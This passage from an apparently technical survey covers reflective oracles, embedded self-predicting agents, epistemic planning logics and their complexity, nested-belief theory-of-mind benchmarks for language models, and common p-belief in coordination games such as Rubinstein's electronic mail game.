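3. If no extension is consistent, go back and try a different table.

Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search can return to it only finitely often, and every answer eventually stops changing. But the program cannot determine which return is the last, so an agent that needs an answer now cannot determine whether the current guess will last. The number of tables also grows very quickly. Even if we count only the answers about output 1, stage 10 has more than 10³⁰ possible tables.

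The agents must also all use the same oracle. Reflective oracles can differ on programs that run forever and on questions where a random answer is allowed, and these differences can affect what agents do. If Ann and Bob both win whenever they choose the same side of a coin, then both choosing heads is an equilibrium, as is both choosing tails, and the oracle determines which one they expect. With different oracles, they might expect different equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify in general, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

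### Agents that predict themselves

To predict Bob's beliefs about her, Ann also has to consider how she appears to him. Meulemans and colleagues therefore study *embedded* agents, which treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. Each of Ann's hypotheses now describes a whole universe as a program that generates both her actions and her observations. She learns about herself the same way she learns about everything else.

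Their main tool is the *reflective universal inductor*, which combines the forecasts of all programs of a certain kind and gives simpler programs more weight. These programs can consult an oracle about the predictor itself, so a universe can contain agents that use the same predictor. Proving that it exists requires resolving the same circularity as before, since the predictor depends on the programs, which depend on the oracle, which depends on the predictor.

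No ordinary program could compute the predictor. If one could, another program could always output a bit that the predictor had given a probability below 0.6. The predictor would never learn to predict that other program, even though it would be one of the predictor's hypotheses.

With the oracle, a program can try the same trick by asking whether its next bit will be 1 with probability above 1/2 and then outputting the opposite. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that the predictor's forecasts become accurate for every program of this kind. From some point on, the predictor must therefore give 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, because any other probability would favor the wrong bit. The oracle's answers must then approach those of a fair coin.

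They also adapt the reflective oracle to embedded agents. Each approach has its own drawbacks:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What the oracle is asked about | The output of any program | The shared predictor's forecast |
| Chance that a program runs for ever | Assigned arbitrarily to 0 or 1 | Left out of the forecast |
| Initial beliefs | Can differ between agents | The same for all agents |
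| Questions before each output | No limit | A limit computed in advance |
| Planning | Any number of steps ahead, even infinitely many | Finitely many steps ahead |

Agents that use the inductor have to approximate their best plans. If they look further ahead and their approximations become more accurate, they approach a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent's actions are nearly optimal according to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens.

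Planning takes more computation the further ahead an agent looks. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are more than a million possible futures over ten steps. Since the theorem requires the agents to look ever further ahead, the computation they may need before each action has no upper limit. Answering the oracle queries takes additional computation.

Planning a fixed number of steps ahead may not be enough for an agent to learn to act optimally. Self-AIXI plans this way, predicting its own later actions instead of planning them. Wyeth and colleagues show that, with a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's own strategy is among the ones it considers possible. But Meulemans and colleagues construct an environment and a measure of simplicity for which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never learns to act optimally by its own standards, even though one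 of its hypotheses is correct.

A subjective equilibrium is also a weak guarantee. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, every combination of deterministic strategies is a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, Ann may repeat a poor action forever because she believes anything else would be catastrophic. She correctly predicts everything she does and sees, but she never tests her belief about the alternatives. Agents can therefore predict each other accurately and still behave very badly unless they also explore.

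Embedded agents can also reach outcomes that ordinary Bayesian agents would reject. An embedded agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy of itself may treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this follows naturally from favouring simple hypotheses, because a program that describes two similar agents can be shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents.

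### Limiting the language by continuity

The reflective oracle developed from an earlier proposal about truth. A language that can describe its own truth predicate normally leads to the liar paradox. Benya Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014) avoids the paradox by limiting which statements the predicate applies to.

The predicate, θ, assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of statements, and the statements can refer to θ. A pair is a permitted question if the statements cannot both be true and each is *open*, meaning that if it is true, it stays true when the values of θ change slightly. The predicate gives 0 if the first statement is true and 1 if the second is true. If neither is true, it can give any value.

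We can construct a version of the liar paradox from these two statements:

- The value of θ for this pair is greater than 1/2.
- The value of θ for this pair is less than 1/2.

Both statements are open, because a number above or below 1/2 stays on the same side after a small enough change. If the value were greater than 1/2, the first statement would be true and the value would have to be 0. If it were less than 1/2, it would have to be 1. So the value is exactly 1/2, and neither statement is true.

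We can't replace the second statement with the negation of the first, "the value is at most 1/2", because that negation is true at exactly 1/2 and becomes false if the value rises at all. If we could, one of the two statements would have to be true and the contradiction would return.

Brandenburger and Keisler's positive language avoids contradiction in a similar way, but uses compact sets instead of open ones. In both cases, the negation of a permitted statement is usually not permitted. The agents can still think about each other's beliefs, but they can't make some of the sharp distinctions that the paradox depends on.

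Fallenstein argues that the restriction does not affect decisions. To choose between two actions, an agent can ask about the pair "the first has a higher expected payoff" and "the second has a higher expected payoff". If the expected payoffs depend continuously on θ, both statements are open. If neither is true, the expected payoffs are equal and any answer will do. Fallenstein adds that such agents defect in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because they play Nash equilibria.

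For every statement of set theory that doesn't mention θ, θ decides whether the statement is true in a fixed model. This makes θ far more powerful than a limit-computable oracle, since even the truths of arithmetic are not limit-computable. In a comment on the proposal, Christiano suggested replacing statements with programs that use random numbers, which is the approach reflective oracles take.

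### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

Agents can also revise their beliefs over time. In *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, Pavlovic and Pavlovic study agents with a universal language, which can describe every process the agents might meet, just as a programming language can describe every computation. They use "complete" to mean that the agent's theory and the model it describes can always be adapted to each other, either by extending the theory or by changing what is true. This differs from Brandenburger and Keisler's use of the word.

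Beliefs can affect what they are about. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Let t(e, a) be what happens in situation a if an agent accepts explanation e, and let {e}(a) be what e predicts. Pavlovic and Pavlovic prove that there is always an explanation e such that

t(e, a) = {e}(a) in every situation a.

In other words, accepting the explanation makes its predictions come true.

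If the universal language is a programming language, an explanation of this kind exists even for a world that always does the opposite of what the agent predicts, as in the example of the contradictory program. The explanation is a program that runs forever, so it makes no prediction for the world to contradict. A reflective oracle gives this program's counterpart a probability of 1/2, while in the universal language the program never produces an answer.

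A second result covers processes that change over time. Suppose that on input a, a process moves from state x to state x′ and produces output b. Pavlovic and Pavlovic construct an explanation E(x) for every state such that

{E(x)}(a) = (E(x′), b).

The explanation for the current state thus predicts both the next output and the explanation the agent will hold afterwards. Since this is true at every later state, the agent can keep testing its beliefs without ever finding a contradiction. Pavlovic and Pavlovic call such explanations testable but unfalsifiable, and warn that AI systems may acquire false beliefs that further learning never corrects.

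The proofs don't show that this is likely. The second construction starts from a given process and predicts its outputs correctly, so an explanation may go unrefuted simply because it is accurate. Both results show that certain explanations exist, but not that a learning system would find them. Pavlovic and Pavlovic acknowledge that they have tested their constructions only on toy examples.

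## Which limited belief languages can AI systems compute with?

Reflective oracles are not computable, so working AI systems represent other agents in weaker languages. Interactive POMDPs describe beliefs with probabilities, up to a fixed order. Dynamic epistemic logic describes how actions change what agents know. Restricted epistemic knowledge bases store beliefs as lists of simple statements. The logic of only-knowing describes everything an agent knows, much as "assumes" does.

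| Language | Can express | Cannot express | Cost of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive POMDP of level 1 | Ann thinks Bob probably expects rain | Ann thinks Bob probably thinks that she expects rain | Grows exponentially with the level |
| Dynamic epistemic logic | Ann knows that Bob does not know whether it is raining | Ann gives rain a probability of 0.8 | Planning is undecidable in general |
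| Restricted knowledge base | Ann believes that Bob does not believe it is raining | Ann believes that it is raining or snowing | Lookup is fast; planning is PSPACE-complete once beliefs become facts |
| Multi-agent only-knowing | All Ann knows is that Bob carries an umbrella | Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong | PSPACE-hard with two or more agents |

A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and every known algorithm for it can take exponential time. No algorithm always gives the right answer to an undecidable problem.

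### Interactive POMDPs

A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a planning model for an agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, updates it after each observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2005 Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi added other agents to the model, in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. Their interactive states describe the world and the other agent together. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) defines them level by level:

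Level 0: s

Level ℓ: (s, b, θ), where b is a probability distribution over the other agent's interactive states of level ℓ − 1.

Here, s is the state of the world, and θ contains anything else about the other agent that affects its behaviour, such as its preferences. Ann's belief at level ℓ is a distribution over interactive states of level ℓ. A level-0 belief is therefore first-order, and a level-1 belief is second-order.

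Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which Ann and Bob face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, -100 for opening the tiger's door and -1 for listening. Listening for growls identifies the tiger's door with 85% accuracy. When either player opens a door, the tiger's position is randomized again, which makes Ann's earlier evidence worthless. She therefore needs to know how close Bob is to opening a door. With one move left, Bob opens a door if he assigns a probability above 0.9 to the tiger being behind the other one.

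Suppose that neither player knows anything yet, and that Ann knows this about Bob. She can work out that he will listen, and that his probability for "left" will become 0.85 or 0.15 depending on what he hears. She then hears a growl on the left herself:

| Tiger | Bob's probability for "left" | Ann's probability before her growl | Ann's probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
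| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The growl she heard also raises her probability that Bob leans towards "left" from 0.5 to 0.745. If he hears a second growl on the left, his own probability for "left" rises to about 0.97, which is high enough for him to open the other door.

To predict Bob's action, Ann has to solve his planning problem as well as her own. If she considers M models of the other agent at each level, a level-ℓ problem requires solving on the order of M^ℓ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, she has to solve about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Each POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of steps and undecidable for an unlimited number. The memory and computation needed to update beliefs also grow exponentially with the number of agents. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) reports that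 an earlier method found good plans for groups of five agents when it could not exploit special structure in the problem.

Some of this computation is needed because information is hidden. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a simpler model in which both agents see the state of the world, so Ann only has to predict Bob's strategy. At level 0 she assumes he acts at random, and each higher level reuses the solutions of the levels below. Solving level k takes time proportional to kh|S|², where h is the number of steps and |S| the number of states, so the time grows only linearly with the level. When the state is hidden, *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses random samples to approximate the nested beliefs.

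Brandenburger and Keisler's puzzle does not arise in these models. A level-ℓ Ann only considers Bobs of lower levels, who only consider Anns of still lower levels, so no chain of possibilities leads back to the state it started from. But this restriction also means that no agent can represent another of its own level or above. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi warn that such an agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, and they trace the difficulty to the same kind of self-reference that Brandenburger studied.

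### Planning with dynamic epistemic logic

Dynamic epistemic logic has no fixed limit on nesting. Its formulas have the grammar

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Kᵢφ | C_G φ,

where p is a basic fact, Kᵢφ means that agent i knows φ, and C_G φ means that φ is common knowledge in the group G. A state is a set of possible worlds, together with a record of which worlds each agent considers possible from each world. An action consists of events, each with a precondition that must be true for it to happen and sometimes a postcondition that changes facts. The action also specifies which events each agent cannot tell apart. To apply it, we pair every world with every event that could happen there. An agent considers a new pair possible if it considered both the world and the event possible.

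*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two generals, Ann and Bob, who communicate through a messenger the enemy may capture. At first there are two worlds, because Bob doesn't know whether Ann has decided to attack. After Ann's message arrives there are three, because Ann doesn't know whether it arrived. After Bob's reply arrives there are four, because Bob doesn't know whether Ann received it. Each successful trip adds another world and another order of knowledge, so a planner may have to search through infinitely many states.

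The *plan existence problem* is to decide whether some sequence of the available actions leads from the initial state to one where a goal formula is true. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), this is undecidable even with two agents, no common knowledge, and actions that never change facts. Researchers then limited the order of the beliefs allowed in preconditions. The case with first-order beliefs and no changes to facts remained open until *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proved that it is undecidable too.

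The proof turns an undecidable puzzle, Post's correspondence problem, into a planning problem. The puzzle provides several types of tile, each with one string of digits on top and another below. We have to line up tiles, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows match. Suppose the tiles are 1/101, 10/00 and 011/11. Placing the first, third, second and third tiles in that order gives 101110011 in both rows.

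In Achilleos's construction, two chains of worlds store the two rows. A plan first adds tiles, one per action, by lengthening both chains. Later actions each remove the last digit from both chains if the digits match. The goal is true only when both chains have shrunk to nothing, so a plan exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Preconditions about first-order beliefs are enough because each event only needs to check a world's immediate neighbours.

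Other restrictions do make the problem decidable:

| Restriction | Plan existence |
|---|---|
| Preconditions about first-order beliefs, no changes to facts | Undecidable |
| A single agent that knows what it does not know | Decidable |
| Preconditions and postconditions about facts only | Decidable |
| Preconditions about facts only, no changes to facts | PSPACE-complete |
| Certain simple actions, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |

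Even when preconditions and postconditions are only about facts, the best general bound in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* is a tower of n + 1 exponentials for a goal of order n. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) extends some of the decidable cases to a language with "for every" and "for some".

Burigana and colleagues limit what agents can know about each other instead of what actions can mention. Their commutativity axiom is

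KᵢKⱼφ → KⱼKᵢφ.

The axiom says that if Ann knows that Bob knows something, then Bob knows that Ann knows it, and vice versa. This bounds the size of the states, which leaves only finitely many to search. The axiom suits teams whose members can see each other's actions and messages. It fails for the generals once the first message arrives, because Bob then knows that Ann knows about the attack, but Ann does not know that Bob knows.

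Burigana and colleagues also study a weaker axiom, in which only b repetitions of "Ann knows that Bob knows that" commute. For b greater than 1, planning is still decidable with two agents but undecidable with three or more, so no general planning algorithm exists for those larger groups.

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) keeps the full language for actions but limits how deeply the planner reasons. Its algorithm merges worlds that agree up to a chosen order of knowledge, and is sound and complete for plans within that bound.

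### Turning beliefs into facts

A classical planner looks for a sequence of actions in a world where every fact is simply true or false. Such planners are highly optimised, so it is useful to treat beliefs as if they were ordinary facts. *Proper epistemic knowledge bases*, which Gerhard Lakemeyer and Yves Lespérance introduced in 2012, make this possible. Each is a list of statements with the grammar

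ℓ ::= p | ¬p | Bᵢℓ | ¬Bᵢℓ,

where Bᵢ means "agent i believes". The list itself does the work of "and" between statements, but there is no "or".

If the list is consistent, any statement of this form that follows from it also follows from a single item on it, so a program can check the items one at a time without combining them.

A classical planner needs a finite list of facts, so the order of beliefs must have a limit. *E-PDDL* (2021), a standard format for describing epistemic planning problems, includes a field for this limit because a planner called RP-MEP needs it. Ten basic facts give 20 statements without beliefs, counting negations. With three agents, each further order multiplies the number by six, because any of the three can believe or fail to believe each statement. That gives 120 first-order statements, 720 second-order and 4,320 third-order. The resulting planning problem is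 always decidable, but it grows exponentially with the highest order.

Without "or", the basic grammar cannot express some ordinary beliefs, such as "Ann believes that Bob knows whether it is raining." This means that, according to Ann, Bob believes correctly either that it is raining or that it is not. Such a belief gives Ann a reason to ask Bob if she wants to find out. Later researchers added "knows whether" as a separate operator.

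### Only-knowing

A list of Ann's beliefs does not by itself tell us what she doesn't believe. If the list contains only "Bob carries an umbrella", we would like to conclude that she has no opinion on whether he wears a raincoat. Hector Levesque's logic of only-knowing, from 1990, allows this conclusion. It adds to the usual logic of knowledge an operator O, defined by

Oφ: φ is true in every world the agent considers possible, and false in every world it rules out.

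This is the definition of "assumes", applied to worlds instead of to another agent's states.

For a single agent, a world only has to specify the facts. With two agents, the possibilities Ann considers must also specify what Bob believes, which may include beliefs about her. An ordinary possible-worlds model usually leaves out some of these possibilities, and then whether p is all Ann knows depends on which ones the modeller included.

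Halpern and Lakemeyer, in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, review an approach that uses a canonical model built from sentences. They also propose axioms for the operator and a semantics that matches them, but concede that this semantics is not as natural as they would like. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) instead keeps Levesque's simple worlds and builds beliefs up to a fixed depth:

1. A state of depth 1 is a set of worlds.
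2. A state of depth k is a set of pairs, each of which combines a world with a state of the other agent of depth k − 1.

We evaluate a sentence at a depth that covers all its nested beliefs. If Ann knows only that it is raining, she cannot rule out any state of Bob's beliefs that is compatible with the rain, so she does not know whether he knows it is raining.

The number of states grows as fast as in Abramsky and Zvesper's construction of a model in stages. With a single basic fact, there are already 2¹²⁶ − 1 non-empty sets at depth 3. Practical systems therefore have to reason with formulas instead of listing the states. This is still hard, because the logic includes the ordinary logic of nested belief, which is already PSPACE-complete for two agents. Riccardo Rosati showed that reasoning about only-knowing is easier with a single agent and no quantifiers, at the second level of the polynomial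 hierarchy.

Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem does not apply to this bounded semantics. In a belief model, Ann has a single set of states, which specify her beliefs, and Bob's beliefs are about those same states. In the bounded semantics, Ann's states of depth k specify her beliefs about Bob's states of depth k − 1, which specify his beliefs about her states of depth k − 2. At each depth, Ann can only-know any statement about the states below, but D has no counterpart because no state appears in its own description.

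The theorem would apply if we collected all the states into one belief model and let the agents describe it in first-order logic. If they had only the operators for knowing and only-knowing, they could not express D. The answer would then be less clear, and the question would be close to Zvesper's unsettled conjecture about adding "assumes" to his language.

*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) develops a related idea that is closer to how programs store information. Each agent has a list of explicit beliefs, and in one version of the semantics, the agent considers possible exactly the worlds where everything on its list is true. These beliefs can be about what is on other agents' lists, but not about what those agents consider possible as a result. The lists therefore determine what each agent considers possible without circularity.

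### Nested beliefs in language models

Language models can write about beliefs of any order, because English sentences can always take another "thinks that". To answer questions about such beliefs, a model must also keep track of who has seen what. Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*.

Many tests of higher-order beliefs use Hi-ToM, a 2023 set of stories in which characters move objects, enter and leave rooms, and sometimes lie to each other. As *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) explains, each story has five questions, ranging from where an object really is to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is (a fourth-order question). Each question has 15 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time.

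In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step reasoning with RecToM on 80 questions of each order. RecToM first reconstructs the story as the first character sees it, then reconstructs the second character's view from within that version, and so on. The final question is then where the object is in the last version. Lei and colleagues prove that the resulting beliefs are consistent and that each character has correct beliefs about what it does and does not believe.

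| Accuracy on Hi-ToM (%) | Third order, step by step | Fourth order, step by step | Third order, RecToM | Fourth order, RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.0 | 83.8 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.8 | 85.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.5 | 58.8 | 100 | 97.5 |

Longer reasoning does not always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine older models. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on Hi-ToM at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 55%, against 69% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering. But Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens where they could, which may have cut off some answers. DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly the length of 2,048 tokens.

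An earlier paper, *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), used dynamic epistemic logic to check a model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues wrote a simulator that computes the correct beliefs after each sentence of a story, and used its results to train a verifier that scores each step of an answer. A small model then wrote up to 1,024 answers, and the verifier's scores determined which to use. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 37% to 82.5% on third-order questions and from 37% to 75% on fourth-order ones. Taking the most common answer without the verifier did not help. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Wu and colleagues chose the best of four scoring rules for each question. They also trained the verifier on stories from Hi-ToM's own generator.

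Hi-ToM's questions are easier than their wording suggests. Suppose that Ann and Bob together watch someone move a cake to a crate. That single event answers the second-order question "Where does Ann think Bob thinks the cake is?" If Ann then secretly sees the cake go into a cupboard, her own belief about where it is changes, but her belief about what Bob thinks still depends on the first event. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's *effective order* as the number of different events that settle its successive layers, "Ann thinks", "Ann thinks Bob thinks" and so on.

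By this measure, only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions are really fourth-order. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. For 55 of these 120 questions, the dataset contains two copies with different official answers. You et al. also examined a test on which language models had matched adults at up to "sixth order", and found no statement in it with an effective order above three.

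They therefore wrote a new benchmark, HopToM, with 1,000 questions whose effective order equals their stated order, up to the fifth. The scores below are for answers without step-by-step reasoning:

| Accuracy on HopToM (%) | First order | Third order | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
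| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

When You and colleagues allowed extended reasoning, the average rose to 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. People also did badly, answering only 6.7% of fourth-order questions correctly, but this was a small pilot in which they could not reread the stories. You and colleagues examined two open-weight models more closely and found that many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question. At the fourth order, such answers made up 75% of Gemma 4 31B's errors and half of Qwen3-32B's.

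Accuracy that falls only slowly as the order of belief rises is therefore weak evidence of nested reasoning. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models and found that their accuracy fell less steeply than people's, but comparisons with control questions did not show that the models reasoned better about nested beliefs. *OmniToM* (2026) measured how well models identify the beliefs in a story. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53% for first-order beliefs and 55% for all higher orders together.

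Results on logic puzzles are similar. In the muddy children puzzle, each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least a certain number are muddy, then repeatedly asks who knows whether they are muddy, so the children can learn from each other's answers. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models puzzles of this kind with ten agents and used a possible-worlds program to find the correct answers. When each agent saw all the others, a short formula was enough to solve the puzzle, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen3 model were almost perfect. When each agent saw only a random selection of the others, the models' scores on the classic versions fell to between 0.34 and 0.58 out of 1. Changing the story to gymnasts or hospital patients made little difference to scores on the easy puzzles, so the models had learned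 more than the original wording.

A language model can also leave the nested reasoning to another program. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), the language model only translates sentences such as "The player knows that box 2 is empty" into formulas. HopTrace (You et al.) divides the work in a similar way for whole stories. A language model turns the story into a list of records showing what happened, who saw it and who knew that others had seen it. For each layer of a question, an ordinary program then searches backwards for the latest record that answers it.

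With extended reasoning enabled, HopTrace raised average accuracy on HopToM to 83.2% for fourth-order questions and 85.8% for fifth-order questions. Without extended reasoning, it averaged 84.9% on Hi-ToM, compared with 73.3% for step-by-step answers. RecToM scored close to perfect in Lei and colleagues' tests but averaged only 45% on HopToM's fourth-order questions. Harder questions probably don't explain the whole gap, because You and colleagues' version of RecToM also scored only 67.5% on Hi-ToM with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 98.5% in the original paper.

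HopTrace's records cannot express uncertainty or partial trust. Its program follows the same rules that You and colleagues used to determine HopToM's correct answers so, as expected, it answered all 90 sampled questions correctly when it received correct records. With records written by language models, it was right 73% of the time. The errors came from translating the story into records, and Qwen3-32B in particular often left out who had watched whom.

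## How much must agents believe about each other's beliefs to cooperate?

Agents can often coordinate with much less than common knowledge, and sometimes a longer chain of beliefs makes coordination harder. If cooperation did depend on common knowledge, the restrictions that avoid Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem could make cooperation impossible. For example, an agent whose beliefs stop at a fixed order cannot represent common knowledge by listing what each agent knows, because the list has no end.

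### Common knowledge and the electronic mail game

Common knowledge of a statement includes every order of knowledge about it, but *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) uses an equivalent definition that needs only one event. An event is *self-evident* if both agents know about it whenever it happens. A statement is common knowledge if a self-evident event that implies it has happened. For example, when Ann and Bob stand together and hear a loudspeaker announce that the museum is closed, the announcement is self-evident, and every higher order of knowledge follows from it.

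In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that agents can know a great deal about each other and still be far from common knowledge. In his electronic mail game, Ann and Bob each choose A or B. The situation is normal with probability 0.8 and unusual with probability 0.2. Each agent gets 10 if both choose A in the normal situation or B in the unusual one. An agent who chooses B alone loses 20, and all other payoffs are 0.

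Only Ann learns which situation they are in. If it is unusual, her computer sends Bob a message, his computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each agent sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

1. In the normal situation, A is never worse for Ann than B, so suppose she chooses A.
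2. If Bob receives nothing, either the situation is normal (probability 0.8) or Ann's first message failed (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). He is about 98% sure that it is normal and that Ann will choose A, so he chooses A.
3. If Ann has sent one message and received no reply, either her message failed (0.1) or Bob's reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that hers failed is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and in that case Bob chooses A. Choosing B would give her at most 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 20, or about −5.8. Choosing A gives her 0, so she chooses A.
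4. If Bob has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, he faces the same calculation about Ann, so he also chooses A.

The last step repeats for any number of messages, so Ann and Bob never choose B. A more reliable network doesn't help, because if each message fails with probability ε, the probability that an agent's own last message failed is 1/(2 − ε), which is always above one half. Ann and Bob get 8 on average, the same as if they could not communicate, whereas common knowledge of the situation would let them get 10.

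### Common p-belief

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet weakened common knowledge in 1989 by replacing certainty with a probability p. An event is *p-evident* if both agents give it a probability of at least p whenever it happens. A statement is *common p-belief* if a p-evident event has happened, and both agents give the statement a probability of at least p whenever that event happens.

This measure stays low in the electronic mail game. Let Z be a p-evident event that happens only in the unusual situation, and take the shortest exchange in which Z happens. One of the agents cannot distinguish this exchange from one with one fewer message, in which Z does not happen. That agent gives the longer exchange a probability of at most 0.47, so p cannot be higher than 0.47.

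Without the confirmations, Ann's computer sends one message and Bob's never replies. When the message arrives, Bob is certain that it has and Ann gives its arrival probability 0.9, so it is common 0.9-belief that the situation is unusual. Ann can now choose B in the unusual situation, and Bob can choose B if he receives the message. Ann expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from B and 0 from A. Averaged over both situations, Ann gets 9.4 and Bob 9.8. The confirmations prevented coordination because each one gave one of the agents something new to be unsure about.

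We can also calculate how large p has to be in this game. Suppose each agent chooses B whenever they give Z a probability of at least p. If Z happens, both choose B, so an agent who chooses B has a probability of at least p of getting 10 more than from A. In the worst remaining case, the situation is normal and the other agent chooses A, so B gives 30 less than A. B is the best choice if 10p ≥ 30(1 − p), so p = 3/4 is enough. B becomes more attractive if the other agent chooses it in more cases. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and is higher if the loss from a failed attempt is larger.

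Common p-belief also limits how much agents can disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event E are common knowledge, those current probabilities are equal. Monderer and Samet extended this result to common p-belief, and Zvika Neeman later tightened their bound, showing that the two probabilities can differ by at most 1 − p.

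To see why, let C be the event that the agents' current probabilities are common p-belief, and let e be the initial probability of E given C. Ann's probability for E is the same in all the cases where she gives C a probability of at least p, and C makes up at least a fraction p of these cases. So her probability for E must lie between pe and pe + (1 − p). Bob's must lie in the same range, so the two probabilities differ by at most 1 − p.

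To find out which properties of probability this result needs, Pacuit and Yang replace probabilities with *plausibility measures*, whose values need not be numbers and may not all be comparable. The values must have a form of addition for mutually exclusive events. The original proof also needs a form of multiplication, which combines the plausibility of X given Y with that of Y given Z to give the plausibility of X given Z. They give a second proof that replaces multiplication with conditions on how plausibilities compare, and show that neither set of requirements implies the other. Their results cover lexicographic beliefs, among others. The results concern agreement rather than coordination, which also depends on what the agents stand to gain or lose.

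### Agents with a finite depth of reasoning

The definitions above suggest that an agent needs to recognise only one suitable event, rather than follow an endless chain of beliefs. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2012) makes this precise for agents who reason only to a finite depth. In Kets's type spaces, Ann may be unable to tell some of Bob's types apart, in which case she assigns a probability to those types as a group but not to each one.

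In Kets's main example, Ann and Bob may or may not have eye contact, and a burglary may or may not have taken place. The table lists the four types with eye contact, which are the same for both agents. The four types without eye contact follow the same pattern.

| Type | What it is certain of | What it believes about the other agent's type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eye contact, burglary | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | Eye contact, burglary | 3 or 4 |
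| 3 | Eye contact, no burglary | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | Eye contact, no burglary | 3 or 4 |

If Ann is type 1, she believes there was a burglary and that Bob believes it too, since his types 1 and 2 both do. But his type 1 believes she believes it, and his type 2 believes she doesn't. She can't tell these types apart, so she has no belief about whether Bob thinks she believes it, and her depth of reasoning is 2.

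Yet Ann and Bob have common belief that they have eye contact. All four types in the table believe it, and each is certain that the other agent is also one of these four. The infinitely many statements about what each believes the other believes are all equivalent to the statement that they have eye contact. Kets proves that, in general, an agent of depth d can have beliefs about a higher-order event if and only if that event is equivalent to one of order d or lower.

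Limited depth can even make coordination easier. Rubinstein's argument requires an extra step of reasoning for every message, so agents of depth 2 cannot follow it very far. Suppose Bob cannot distinguish an Ann who has received his confirmation from one who has not, and expects her to choose B whenever she knows that the situation is unusual. He then chooses B after one message. Once his confirmation arrives, Ann knows that Bob knows about the situation, so she also chooses B if she expects him to do so whenever he knows. Whether they coordinate in this way depends on how each expects the types they cannot tell apart to act.

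A later version of the paper, *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2021), proves that every belief hierarchy of finite or infinite depth belongs to some type in one of these spaces. But unlike ordinary probabilistic types, these types have no universal type space. Suppose Ann has an opinion about whether it will rain but does not think about Bob's beliefs at all, and every type of Bob believes that her opinion is correct. Suppose we then map this space into a larger one that adds types of Bob who believe she is wrong. An ordinary type of Ann could exclude the added types by giving them probability 0, but this Ann can't because she does not distinguish between any of Bob's types.

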